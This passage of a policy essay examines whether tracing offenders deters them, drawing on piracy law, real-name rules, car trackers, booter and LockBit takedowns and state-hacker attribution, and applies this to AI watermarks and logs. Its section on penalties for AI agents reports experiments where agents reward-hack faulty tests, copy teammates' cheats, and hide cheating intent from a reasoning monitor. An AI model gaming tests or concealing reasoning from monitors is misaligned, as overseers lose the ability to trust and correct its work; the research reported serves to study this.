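A Swedish law that came into force on 1 April 2009 made it possible to identify people who shared music and films illegally. A record company or film studio with evidence against an internet address could ask a court to order the internet provider to name the subscriber. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which did not introduce such a law at the time. Over the first six months, the law reduced internet traffic by 16% and increased music sales by 36%. The rise in sales suggests that people downloaded less, rather than just hiding it better.

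After six months both effects had almost disappeared. TorrentFreak (2014), a news site about file sharing, reports that only the gain in digital sales lasted, and quotes the study's explanation, "few and slow legal processes". Five audiobook publishers had asked for a subscriber's identity on the day the law took effect, but their case and the others went to appeal. By October 2010, when Adermon and Liang published a working paper on the law, rights holders had not obtained any names. Several internet providers had also announced that they would destroy the records linking IP addresses to customers, although the three largest had not.

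The law may not have caused all of the initial fall. Four people behind The Pirate Bay, a Swedish website that was then the largest of its kind, were on trial in the same weeks, and a court found them guilty on 17 April. File sharers may have been reacting partly to the trial, which was about punishment as much as identification. But the timing fits the law better. The Local's *Anti-piracy law has little effect on internet use* (2010) reports that traffic fell by 30% on the day after the law took effect, more than two weeks before the verdict.

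Announcing better tracing therefore deterred people in Sweden at first, but the effect disappeared as they noticed that nobody was being traced. If an AI company announced a new watermark, misuse might similarly fall for the first few months, even if the detector hardly worked, and then rise again. An evaluation that covered only those first months would be too favourable.

### Real names in South Korea

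In July 2007 South Korea began requiring large websites to check the identity of anyone who posted a message, using the number the state assigns to each resident. Users could still post under a nickname, but the authorities could find out who they were. The government wanted to reduce insults and libel, both of which could already lead to prison.

In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim studied political discussions on two sites. On a forum where people used nicknames, the share of posts with swear words fell from 5.2% in the 60 days before the law to 3.7% in the 60 days after it. Around the same date a year earlier, it had risen from 6.0% to 6.7%. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share stayed at 4.7%.

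There are two reasons to be careful about this result. According to Cho and Kim, most large Korean sites already checked identities at sign-up, so existing users did not have to do anything new. If so, the law changed people's beliefs about their anonymity more than their actual anonymity. The evidence on who improved is also mixed. Most of the fall came from people who posted more than 15 times a month, but when Cho and Kim followed individuals who had sworn before the law, the heaviest posters among them became more likely to swear again. Some of the worst offenders may have left the forum instead of becoming more polite.

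The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in August 2012. It found that the rule had done little to curb online libel, according to JURIST's *South Korea high court overturns real name requirement for posting online* (2012). A 60-day fall in swearing on one forum is compatible with that finding. But the court objected mainly that the rule restricted everyone's speech to catch a few offenders. It saw less restrictive ways to reach the same goal, according to CYRILLA's case summary, *Identity Verification System on Internet*.

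The rule also had drawbacks that the forum data do not show. Websites had to keep identity records until six months after a post came down, according to a translation published by Open Net (2023), a Korean digital rights group. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular sites, and Index on Censorship (2011) reported that the government then planned to scrap the rule. Open Net also notes that YouTube had avoided the rule by switching off uploads for anyone whose country setting was Korea. AI companies that collect passports to deter misuse would face the same risk of theft, and their customers could turn to services elsewhere.

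Requiring real names may do more to make people careful about what they post than to reduce abuse. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two Chinese investment forums that introduced identity checks at different times, and finds that information quality improved on the forum that had adopted the checks.

### Hidden trackers in cars

*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) studied Lojack, a small hidden radio transmitter that lets police follow a stolen car. Unlike someone who gives a DNA sample, a car thief doesn't know when he can be traced, because nothing on the outside of a car shows that it has Lojack. He therefore can't avoid the cars that do. Car theft fell sharply in cities where Lojack went on sale, while other crimes hardly changed. Because any car might have had a transmitter, Lojack also protected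 owners who hadn't bought one, and buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

Trackers can deter thieves only if thieves know about them. Thieves in these cities could know that some cars had trackers without knowing which ones. A visible device, such as a steering lock, may only send the thief to the next car. This suggests that an AI provider should announce that it watermarks its output but reveal as little as possible about how to find or remove the watermark.

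The comparison with Lojack fails if the offender can choose an unmarked model. A thief cannot tell which cars on a street have Lojack, but someone who wants to make fake videos can look up which generators have no watermark, or download an open-weight generator and remove its watermark. Hidden marks would deter more like Lojack if users could not tell which models carried them. Like the car owners, the companies would also have less reason to pay for protection than society has, because much of the benefit would go to other people.

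### Warnings to anonymous offenders

Two research groups have run randomised trials with offenders who did not know they were in an experiment. Maimon and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up decoy computers for hackers to break into. Some showed intruders a warning, and the rest did not. The first trial used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 computers and recorded 3,768.

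The warning shortened intruders' visits, but it did not make them leave at once or break in less often. For repeated intrusions, the effect was weaker on computers with faster internet connections, which are more useful to hackers. Shorter visits may mean less damage, but a hacker who needs only a minute to steal a password file can still do it in a shorter visit.

Prichard and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography*, built a decoy website that advertised such material. They randomly assigned the 419 people who tried to enter to five groups. One group went straight through, and the other four each saw a different message first. Two messages described the harm that such pornography can do, and two described the possible legal consequences. More people turned back after the legal warnings than after the warnings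 about harm.

As far as they knew, these visitors were anonymous, but a single sentence still changed what some of them did. AI companies could cheaply run a similar trial by showing some users who make suspicious requests a reminder that the company keeps logs. But the trial with the decoy website recorded only whether people continued to that site. Someone who turned back could have found the same material elsewhere, and a chatbot user who saw the reminder could switch to another chatbot.

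### Certainty and severity

The DNA results agree with Nagin's conclusion, from a much larger body of research, that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. One reason may be that most of a severe punishment is far in the future. A burglar sentenced to ten years in prison instead of five would not notice the difference until the sixth year. Doleac suggests that offenders' lack of concern for the distant future may explain why longer American sentences have done little to deter them. By Doleac's estimate, which leaves out the loss of privacy, preventing one serious crime costs about $7,600 through longer sentences, at least $26,300 through hiring police, and under $600 through adding people to a DNA database.

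Nagin's conclusion is about the chance of being caught. It does not show that identification deters when no punishment follows, and the Swedish law suggests that such an effect wears off. Much of the evidence also comes from studies of police patrols. An officer on a street corner can deter a robbery because the robber would probably fail or be arrested on the spot, which is closer to prevention than to tracing. Nagin treats catching people afterwards separately and finds less evidence that it deters. Watermarks and logs can only help afterwards, so the DNA studies are more relevant to them than most policing research.

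Another objection is that severity sometimes has a clear effect. In 2006 Italy released more than 20,000 prisoners early, on the condition that anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) found that each month left on the old sentence reduced the chance of reoffending by about 1.3%. These former prisoners knew exactly how much extra time they faced and that it would follow automatically. Most offenders know neither, so severity may have little effect in practice partly because few people know the penalty.

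For an AI company, both findings support penalties that are modest, quick and well known. A one-week suspension that follows most violations may deter more than a lifetime ban that follows very few. The suspension would not deter anyone who can open a new account in a minute, because even a certain suspension would barely inconvenience them.

### What carries over to AI misuse

Almost everyone in the natural experiments lived within reach of the authorities who could identify them. The Danish study excluded foreigners who were not registered as residents. In the expected-penalty formula, the people studied had a high chance of being reached and a low or moderate chance of being identified, so better identification should matter most for them. None of the studies shows whether a perfect watermark would deter a fraudster abroad.

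The settings also differed in how easily people could avoid identification.

| Setting | Who became easier to identify | How they could avoid it | Closest case in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA databases | Residents with a criminal record | By leaving no DNA, which is very difficult | A customer with a verified identity and an earlier warning |
| Swedish file sharing | Customers of Swedish internet providers | By choosing a provider that destroys its records | Users who can choose an AI service that keeps no logs |
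| South Korean comments | Residents who posted on large Korean sites | By posting on a foreign service | Identity checks that only one country requires |
| Hidden car trackers | Anyone who stole a car in a city with Lojack | By stealing cars elsewhere | Watermarks in many models, when users cannot tell which |

DNA identifies offenders unusually well because people shed skin cells all the time. Anker and colleagues doubt that any but the most sophisticated offenders would bleach a crime scene, and matches in the Danish database rose after the reform. Most evidence of AI misuse is easier to avoid leaving. A user can paraphrase a watermarked text, borrow an account or run an open-weight model at home. The Danish ratio of 2.7 is therefore a poor guide to what a new watermark would achieve, even in Denmark.

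In Denmark, registration reduced reconviction within a year by 71% among men with no previous charges and by 30% among the rest. If AI misuse is similar, traceable accounts should work best on people who are curious, careless or tempted for the first time, such as a student who tries to make a sexual deepfake of a classmate. An AI company could test this by telling some users after a first violation that it has recorded their identity, and comparing them with similar users who receive an ordinary warning. Professional criminals would probably respond less, and they may account for much of the serious harm.

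### Penalties for AI agents

AI agents increasingly break rules without their users asking them to. Penalties that deter people may not deter agents, which have no career, savings or liberty to lose. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating starts and spreads among agents. A few bear on the closely related question of whether agents behave better when they see a teammate's cheating fail.

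Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. Vaid told them not to tamper with the tests or write code tailored to them, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading). Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams, each agent could see its teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

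The experiment closest to a test of deterrence added a line to the team's record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had received a penalty. The share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. The line announced both the reversal and the penalty, so the experiment cannot show whether the penalty alone made a difference. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The next agent saw the code and the verdict, and still cheated in 34% of cases.

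Agents working together therefore cheated far more than agents working alone, even when cheats were very likely to be detected in full view of the other agents. Vaid offers two explanations for the spread. The first is that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, which fits the fact that they copied accepted cheats much more often than rejected ones. The second is that they learn the method from a teammate's code, which showed how to pass a faulty test that all the honest solutions failed. News that a burglar went to prison does not usually teach people how to break into a house, but an agent that reads a rejected cheat learns how to cheat as well as that the cheat was rejected. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

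These experiments do not settle whether an agent would respond to a threat against itself, because the penalty fell on a teammate and nobody told the agents that they would be next. It is also unclear what a penalty for an agent would be. Developers can punish behaviour during training, but that works by changing the model, not by giving it a reason to hold back. Punishment during training can also make cheating harder to detect. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised models whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to.

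Early warnings from other agents worked better than rejection. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the same kind of warning. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it has passed hidden tests, which would make the cheat fail instead of penalising it later.

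The choice of model mattered more than any of the labels or warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one. This may not hold in other settings, since another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Vaid suggests that training may partly explain why the models behave so differently. If so, Opus 5.5's training helped prevent this kind of cheating before any offence occurred.

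## Police action against anonymous criminals abroad

Danish police knew who the men in their DNA database were and could usually find them, but cybercrime investigators often know an offender only by a nickname and may be unable to arrest him even after learning his real name. Researchers can't follow these offenders individually to see who reoffends, so they count attacks or payments across a whole criminal market before and after the police act.

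Statisticians call this design an interrupted time series. They fit a model to the weekly counts, allowing for long-term growth and seasonal effects such as school holidays. They then measure how far the real counts fall below the model's prediction, and for how long. If attacks had been growing quickly, an operation may have worked even if the count only stopped rising. The main weakness is the lack of a control group, which means that anything else that happened in the same weeks can look like an effect of the operation.

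### Denial-of-service attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month, often to people who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. Buying one is illegal in most countries, though many customers think it is legal.

Booters often send small requests to badly configured computers around the world, forging the victim's address as the sender. The computers then send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers run decoys that look like these computers, so they can count attacks and see who is targeted without knowing who ordered the attacks.

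*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used these counts to study police action between June 2016 and April 2019, when the number of attacks was growing by about 1% a week. The last column of the table gives the size of each effect multiplied by its duration, so a 30% fall for 13 weeks is equivalent to stopping all attacks for 3.9 weeks.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration | Equivalent weeks without attacks |
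|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | −30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentence in the case of vDOS, a booter (December 2017) | −24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators (April 2018) | −21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentence for an author of Mirai, a program for hijacking devices to use in attacks (October 2018) | −40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
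| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three alleged operators (December 2018) | −32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The longest-lasting effect followed a phone call between an FBI agent and the owner of HackForums, who then closed the section where booters advertised. Customers could no longer easily find or compare booters. Police had arrested four alleged booter operators in two sets of arrests over the previous two months, but neither set was followed by a separate significant fall.

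Court sentences had no consistent effect. The largest fall came after the Mirai sentence, but it varied widely between countries, and Collier and colleagues note that other events may have disrupted the market at the time. In April 2017 a British court sentenced the operator of another booter to 24 months, and no significant fall followed. A significant fall did follow the vDOS sentence, which was shorter and suspended. Collier and colleagues also cite a study by Ladegaard in which publicity about harsh sentences seemed to increase sales on online drug markets.

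The method may also overstate the effect of police action. Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks dropped below the prediction and then matched them to events in the news. They had about a dozen arrests, sentences and seizures to choose from in under three years, so some matches could be coincidences.

An advertising campaign provides better evidence because it covered only one country. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for seven or eight months, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. A British court also imposed the vDOS sentence in December 2017, but this probably does not explain the difference, because the fall that followed the sentence in Britain lasted only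 three weeks.

Collier and colleagues think the advertisements undermined a common belief among customers that booters were harmless and practically legal. They doubt that the advertisements worked by making customers recalculate their risks. But telling people that something is illegal also warns them that they could be punished, and legal warnings had some effect in the randomised trials too. Under either explanation, the police did not need to know who was searching.

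### The takedowns from 2022

A much larger operation began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of all booters then operating. Police arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. In May 2023 a second wave took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had lost domains in the first.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that the first wave of seizures reduced attacks by 20–40% for at most about six weeks, and that the second had no clear effect. Even 20% may overstate the first wave's effect, because attacks often fall around Christmas. In two of the study's four datasets, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The other two show no significant fall that year, so the seizures probably had some effect of their own.

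Many booters soon came back. Of the 48 in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, typically within two days. Most of the revived first-wave sites kept nearly the same name, changing only the ending of the address, such as .com. Customers need a name they recognise, but a familiar name also makes the site easier for police to find.

The revived sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, but the number of attacks still recovered. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters may have taken over the business or that customers may have found other ways to attack. In 2018, by contrast, a single surviving booter ended up with about 60% of the market.

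The first wave persuaded some operators to stop. Twenty-three of the 48 booters never returned, and one operator wrote that the income was risky and that more police action was coming. The second wave hit mostly people who had already decided to carry on, which may explain why it achieved so little.

British police also tried to make customers distrust the market. They set up fake booters and showed a warning to people who registered. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in the two months around the first wave, but interest faded within about a week of peaking. Vu and colleagues found that members of HackForums worried more about arrest than they had five years earlier, although only a few posts discussed it.

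Booter customers were not especially anonymous. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a proxy that hid the visitor's address, and 37% came from the United States. Police could probably have traced many customers but have preferred to warn them, believing that most are minors. The short-lived effects are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if many customers expected a penalty.

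Police have continued the campaign, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that they seized another 53 domains in April 2026. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a summary of the research by Vu and colleagues, describes the aim as "ensuring the market never feels stable again". By that standard, a six-week effect is useful if police have the resources to repeat it, though the second wave suggests that repetition alone may not be enough.

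### The operation against LockBit

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. The LockBit group supplied ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, who carried out the attacks and gave LockBit 20% of each ransom. The security company Trend Micro attributes 25% to 33% of ransomware attacks in 2023 to LockBit. US officials put the total ransoms at more than $500 million, according to The Stack.

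In February 2024 an international police operation called Cronos took over LockBit's servers and the website where it published stolen data. Police arrested two affiliates and used the website to publish what they had learned about the group. On 7 May they named the alleged administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who had offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity. The UK, the US and Australia froze any assets he held there and banned him from entering, and the US offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

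The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that monthly LockBit attacks in the UK had fallen by 73% since February. The agency published this figure on the day it named Khoroshev as LockBit's leader, so the naming and the sanctions cannot have caused the fall. The agency was also assessing its own operation, but later evidence from inside LockBit supports its account.

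In May 2025 an unknown hacker leaked the database of LockBit's new affiliate website. In *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, Gray, Manatova and colleagues checked the database against Bitcoin transactions and compared it with the records police had seized.

| Affiliates who | June 2022 to February 2024 | December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared an attack | 148 | 54 |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 35 |
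| Received a ransom | Up to 80 | 10 |
| Received a ransom, as a share of those who prepared an attack | Up to 54% | 19% |

Gray and colleagues report a steeper decline, from 54% to 11.5%, but the first figure is a share of affiliates and the second a share of victims. The comparison in the table is also imperfect, because the later period lasted only about four months, which gave affiliates less time to collect, and LockBit's administrator claimed that the leak affected only a minor part of the operation. Still, victims paid only about $2.5 million in total, 86% of it in one payment, to a group that had once taken hundreds of millions.

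### Exposure and arrest

Arrests are unlikely to explain LockBit's decline. Police arrested two of its 194 known affiliates in the first phase. Even if both had been as busy as one affiliate the National Crime Agency describes, who prepared 127 attacks, they would have accounted for less than 4% of the more than 7,000 attacks that affiliates prepared in total.

The loss of equipment explains more of LockBit's weakness, but the group was back online within about a week, according to a report that Vu and colleagues cite. Its weakness over the following months seems to be due more to a loss of trust. Affiliates had relied on LockBit to keep their accounts and negotiations secret, and now the police had them. An affiliate might reasonably fear that working with LockBit again would identify him, even if the police did not yet know his real name.

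Ransomware groups also have to persuade victims that payment will get their data back, as the researcher Max Smeets points out in Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect*. Police revealed that LockBit's unlocking software sometimes failed and that the group did not routinely delete stolen data after victims paid. They also announced that up to 114 of the 194 affiliates had apparently never received a ransom. This may have put off new recruits by suggesting that joining LockBit was unprofitable, which is closer to deterrence by denial than to a threat of punishment.

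LockBit's new terms are consistent with a damaged reputation. Affiliates once paid thousands of dollars to join, according to the National Crime Agency, but by December 2024 the fee was $777, and LockBit had dropped its vetting. Gray and colleagues think that experienced affiliates had left and that LockBit was trying to replace them with beginners. But their data begin after the seizures, the arrests and the naming of Khoroshev, so the data can't show how much each contributed to these changes.

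### Safe havens

Khoroshev was based in Russia, according to the UK government's *UK and allies sanction prolific cyber hacker*, so Western police had little chance of arresting him at home even once they knew his name. But their governments could now sanction him. An asset freeze generally prohibits people in the country that imposes it from sending money to the person named. Since Khoroshev, as LockBit's administrator, took a share of each ransom, a victim who paid LockBit now risked breaking the law. Identifying a criminal can therefore reduce his income even if police can't arrest him, because the law still applies to the people who would pay him.

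Safe havens also protect criminals only while they stay there. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* describes how an alleged LockBit developer was arrested at the request of the French authorities while on holiday. In the expected-penalty formula, foreign travel raises the probability of reach above zero. Giving up travel to avoid arrest is also a kind of penalty, though probably a small one compared with the income from a successful ransomware group.

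Criminals may also depend on companies in countries where police can act. In the first wave of booter seizures in 2022, 43 of the 49 domains were registered in the United States, so the FBI could take them without finding their owners. By the second wave, the US share had fallen from 88% to 69%. If booters keep moving to registrars and hosting companies elsewhere, seizures will become harder.

It is less clear whether people in safe havens ignore arrests elsewhere. Attacks on Russian targets did not fall significantly after the Webstresser arrests. Collier and colleagues suggest that this is because of Russia's approach to extradition, assuming that attackers mostly choose targets in their own country. But attacks on Russian targets fell by 37% for two weeks after the British vDOS sentence, which should have frightened Russians even less. Attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled for four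 weeks after the Webstresser arrests, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

### Displacement and the figures for 2026

LockBit's decline has not ended ransomware. Ransom payments were far lower in 2024 than in 2023 (Scott, 2025, *Ransomware Payments Dropped Dramatically Last Year*), but attacks have since increased. Ransomware groups claimed 4,641 victims in the first half of 2026, about 6% more than a year earlier, according to the security company Bitdefender (inside-it.ch, 2026, *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr*). After a quieter second quarter, attacks rose by 19% from June to July (Coker, 2026, *Ransomware Surges in July After Q2 Lull*). *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) reports new highs for the third quarter.

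Other groups now dominate. *Ransomware attacks hit SMBs harder than ever* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes two of them, Qilin and The Gentlemen, competing for first place. This is displacement in the market as a whole, but it doesn't show that LockBit's former affiliates carried out the new attacks. Some may have changed groups, and others may have stopped and been replaced by new criminals. Gray and colleagues cite an earlier study by Meurs and colleagues that found limited displacement after police action against ransomware groups.

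Counts of claimed victims are also a poor measure of how much money criminals make. Groups publish stolen data mainly to pressure victims who haven't paid, so if fewer victims pay, more may appear on the groups' websites even if the number of attacks stays the same. Groups also inflate the counts. The National Crime Agency found that after the seizure LockBit relisted old victims and claimed attacks that used other groups' software.

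Better defences could also explain some of the fall in payments. A British official who worked on the LockBit operation, quoted by Computer Weekly, said that ransomware attacks had levelled off partly because of other police operations and greater awareness among companies. Backups may also have helped, since a company that can restore its files has less reason to pay for a decryption key. But many groups also steal data and threaten to publish it, and *Inside LockBit* (2025) points out that backups don't remove that threat.

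Some criminals rely mainly on stolen data. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns that several groups are telephoning senior partners at law firms to trick them into causing a data breach. Backups would do little to help these firms. Better defences in general also can't easily explain why LockBit did so much worse than its rivals, which would have faced the same defences. The operation probably did lasting damage to LockBit, but its effect on ransomware as a whole is much less certain.

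### Disruption without names

Several of the more successful measures did not require police to identify the offenders. The search advertisements cost a few thousand pounds and reached people whose names the police never learned. Their effect disappeared soon after the campaign ended, and Vu and colleagues note that similar advertisements elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. Closing the HackForums section had the longest-lasting effect in the table and required only the forum owner's cooperation.

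Payment companies can also disrupt a criminal business if they know which accounts it uses. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to a study by Brunt and colleagues, cited by Collier and colleagues. The closures reduced vDOS's income, but it probably remained profitable until police arrested its alleged operators.

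In the LockBit operation, police obtained more than 2,500 decryption keys, which could help victims recover their files without paying a ransom. The keys work even if the affiliate responsible is abroad or unidentified.

Some AI misuse depends on similar services. A website that sells sexual deepfakes needs a hosting company, a way to take payments and a way to attract customers. Hosts, payment companies and search engines could each make its business harder without knowing who runs it. They could do much less about someone who makes the same kind of images at home with an open-weight model and doesn't sell them.

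## Naming, indicting and sanctioning state hackers

LockBit's alleged administrator lived in Russia, but police could still interfere with the customers and ransoms he needed. A state hacker needs neither because a government pays him. That government also protects him from arrest, so the victim's government has to put pressure on his employer. The victim's government can name the state responsible, charge individual officers with crimes, or freeze assets and ban travel. The US government regularly names the states it holds responsible. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* lists 44 campaigns between 2012 and 2024 that the US government attributed to people acting for foreign states.

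### How governments identify the attacker

The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025), by James Siebens and Allison Pytlak, distinguishes technical, legal and political attribution. Technical attribution starts with the traces attackers leave. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to 65 countries and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Three years later, American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence. The attackers had used a known password-stealing routine and disk-wiping code from earlier attacks by Sandworm, a GRU hacking group. Their infrastructure also overlapped with that of a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency.

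Clues like these are useful only if few other hackers would have left them. According to Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), hacking groups share many techniques and tools, sometimes to hide their identities, and analysts often consider these too generic to reveal much. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a certain group was responsible, then find a tool that this group always uses. If half of the other suspects use it too, the chance rises to only 18%, but if one in a hundred does, the chance rises to 92%. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) credits many past identifications to human habits, such as how a group designs its attacks and reuses its code, which AI might make harder to distinguish.

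Intelligence agencies can add evidence from inside the attacker's organisation. In 2018 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Dutch agents had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group and watched its members through a security camera. Such evidence may convince the government that holds it, but publishing it would show the hackers how it was obtained. Governments therefore often publish only their conclusion and ask others to trust it. Even allies may have to take such conclusions on trust. SWP, a German research institute, studied five attacks on the EU and found that the EU relied heavily on American and British intelligence to attribute them.

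### What counts as proof

A state is responsible in international law for what its own organs do, including its army and intelligence services. It is much less often responsible for what private hackers do. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that a state must have effective control over the particular operation to be responsible for a private group's actions. Malik and colleagues explain that financing, organising and equipping the group, selecting its targets and planning the operation as a whole was not enough. Russia is therefore responsible for NotPetya if the six GRU officers did what prosecutors allege, but its responsibility would be far harder to establish if the GRU had paid a criminal gang to do it.

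The law is vaguer about how strong the evidence must be, and no treaty sets a standard for cyberattacks. The International Court of Justice asks for "fully conclusive" evidence of charges as grave as genocide, but disputes over hacking seldom reach a court because states must first accept its jurisdiction. The Tallinn Manual, a guide by legal experts to the law on cyber operations, warns that an attack launched from a government's computers is usually not enough to prove that the government was behind it. Malik and colleagues infer that several independent clues should point to the same state, though this is their interpretation and not an established rule.

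In practice, the accusing government judges its own evidence. It has a legal reason to be careful if it wants to retaliate by breaking one of its own obligations, because this is lawful only against a state that has broken an obligation first. Other responses require different levels of proof.

| Response | Proof required | Who assesses the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | No fixed standard | The accusing government |
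| Sanctions | Usually less than a criminal conviction | The government or, in the EU, the member states together |
| US indictment | Probable cause | A grand jury |
| US conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | A trial jury |
| Retaliation that would otherwise be unlawful | No agreed standard, but hitting the wrong state is unlawful | The retaliating government |

An indictment carries more weight than an accusation but much less than a conviction. Internet Governance Project's *Are Indictments in Absentia an Effective Deterrent for Cyber Attacks* (2019) describes indictments as one of the most authoritative ways to attribute an attack publicly, because prosecutors have to meet a burden of proof. But the defendants rarely appear in an American court, so the evidence usually isn't tested at trial.

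### Why governments sometimes stay silent

A government may stay silent about an attack because it has no good response, as in the Syrian case, or because it needs the attacker's cooperation on trade or security. The Stimson Center notes that some South-East Asian states prefer to complain in private. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, 2025), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, includes three cases that show how much a government's response depends on politics. Costa Rica declared a state of emergency over a ransomware attack in 2022 but never officially linked the group responsible to Russia. Albania cut diplomatic ties with Iran over an attack that year. Iran publicly blamed the United States for an attack in 2019, when tension between them was already high.

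The timing of an accusation can be political too. OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work* (2024) points out that Barack Obama waited several months before blaming Russia for major hacks in 2016, as did Joe Biden before blaming China in 2021. Investigators may have needed the time, but the article suggests that the US government may also have hesitated because it was unsure what an accusation would achieve.

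### The 2014 indictment and the 2015 agreement

The best evidence that pressure can change a state's behaviour comes from China. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking US companies and a trade union for commercial advantage (Keitner, 2019, *Attribution by Indictment*). This was the first US indictment of foreign military hackers, according to *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors* (Machtiger, 2022).

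The officers were unlikely to stand trial, but the following year the US government also threatened sanctions. The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Indictments* describes how China arrested some hackers on an American list immediately before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2015. During the visit, Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage, but the agreement did not cover ordinary spying.

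Chinese hacking of companies did decline, at least the part that security companies could see. In June 2016 the American company FireEye reported that intrusions by groups it believed to be based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the agreement can't explain the whole decline, because FireEye dated its start to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement.

That timing fits the indictment better. It also fits events inside China, where Xi was reorganising the army and cracking down on corruption, which may have discouraged officers from hacking for private gain. FireEye thought Chinese politics and American pressure had both contributed. Part of the decline may also reflect a switch from many clumsy intrusions to a few skilled ones, which are harder to detect.

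It is also unclear how long the restraint lasted. The Cipher Brief warned early on that a few quiet months did not mean a change of strategy, although it said the indictments had added to the pressure. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. That December, prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's civilian intelligence service over Operation Cloud Hopper, a campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Some of the theft may have moved from the army to the intelligence service. Accusations in 2026 that Chinese companies copied American models have since extended the dispute to AI.

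If American pressure did work, the threat of sanctions probably mattered more than the criminal charges. The charges carried a low expected penalty because prosecutors could identify the officers but not reach them. Sanctions could reach Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets, because many of them did business with the United States. The American demand was also narrow. China could stop stealing for its companies, or promise to, and continue the espionage that mattered more to its government.

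### NotPetya and later Russian attacks

Pressure on Russia has had no comparable success. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, eight months after the attack. *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions* (Rusinova and Martynova, 2023), a study by two legal scholars in Moscow, reports that the United States imposed sanctions that year and the EU did so in 2020. Sandworm continued to operate, and *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) reports that its activity in Ukraine spilled over into Poland in December 2025. That month, hackers attacked many small Polish energy sites at once, but defenders stopped them before they could disrupt the grid.

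No later attack that governments have attributed to Russia seems to have cost as much as NotPetya. The accusations might be part of the reason, but if the worldwide damage was an accident, Russia also had its own reasons not to repeat it, including the risk to Russian companies. Nobody has documented whether anyone in Moscow authorised the program to spread beyond Ukraine.

The penalties also came slowly. The EU imposed sanctions in October 2020 for the 2015 hack of the German parliament. CSIS's *Games States Play in Cyberspace* asks whether hackers might become more aggressive if they can expect a year or more to pass before any charges. A five-year delay gives a government time to finish an operation, use what it stole and replace the people involved.

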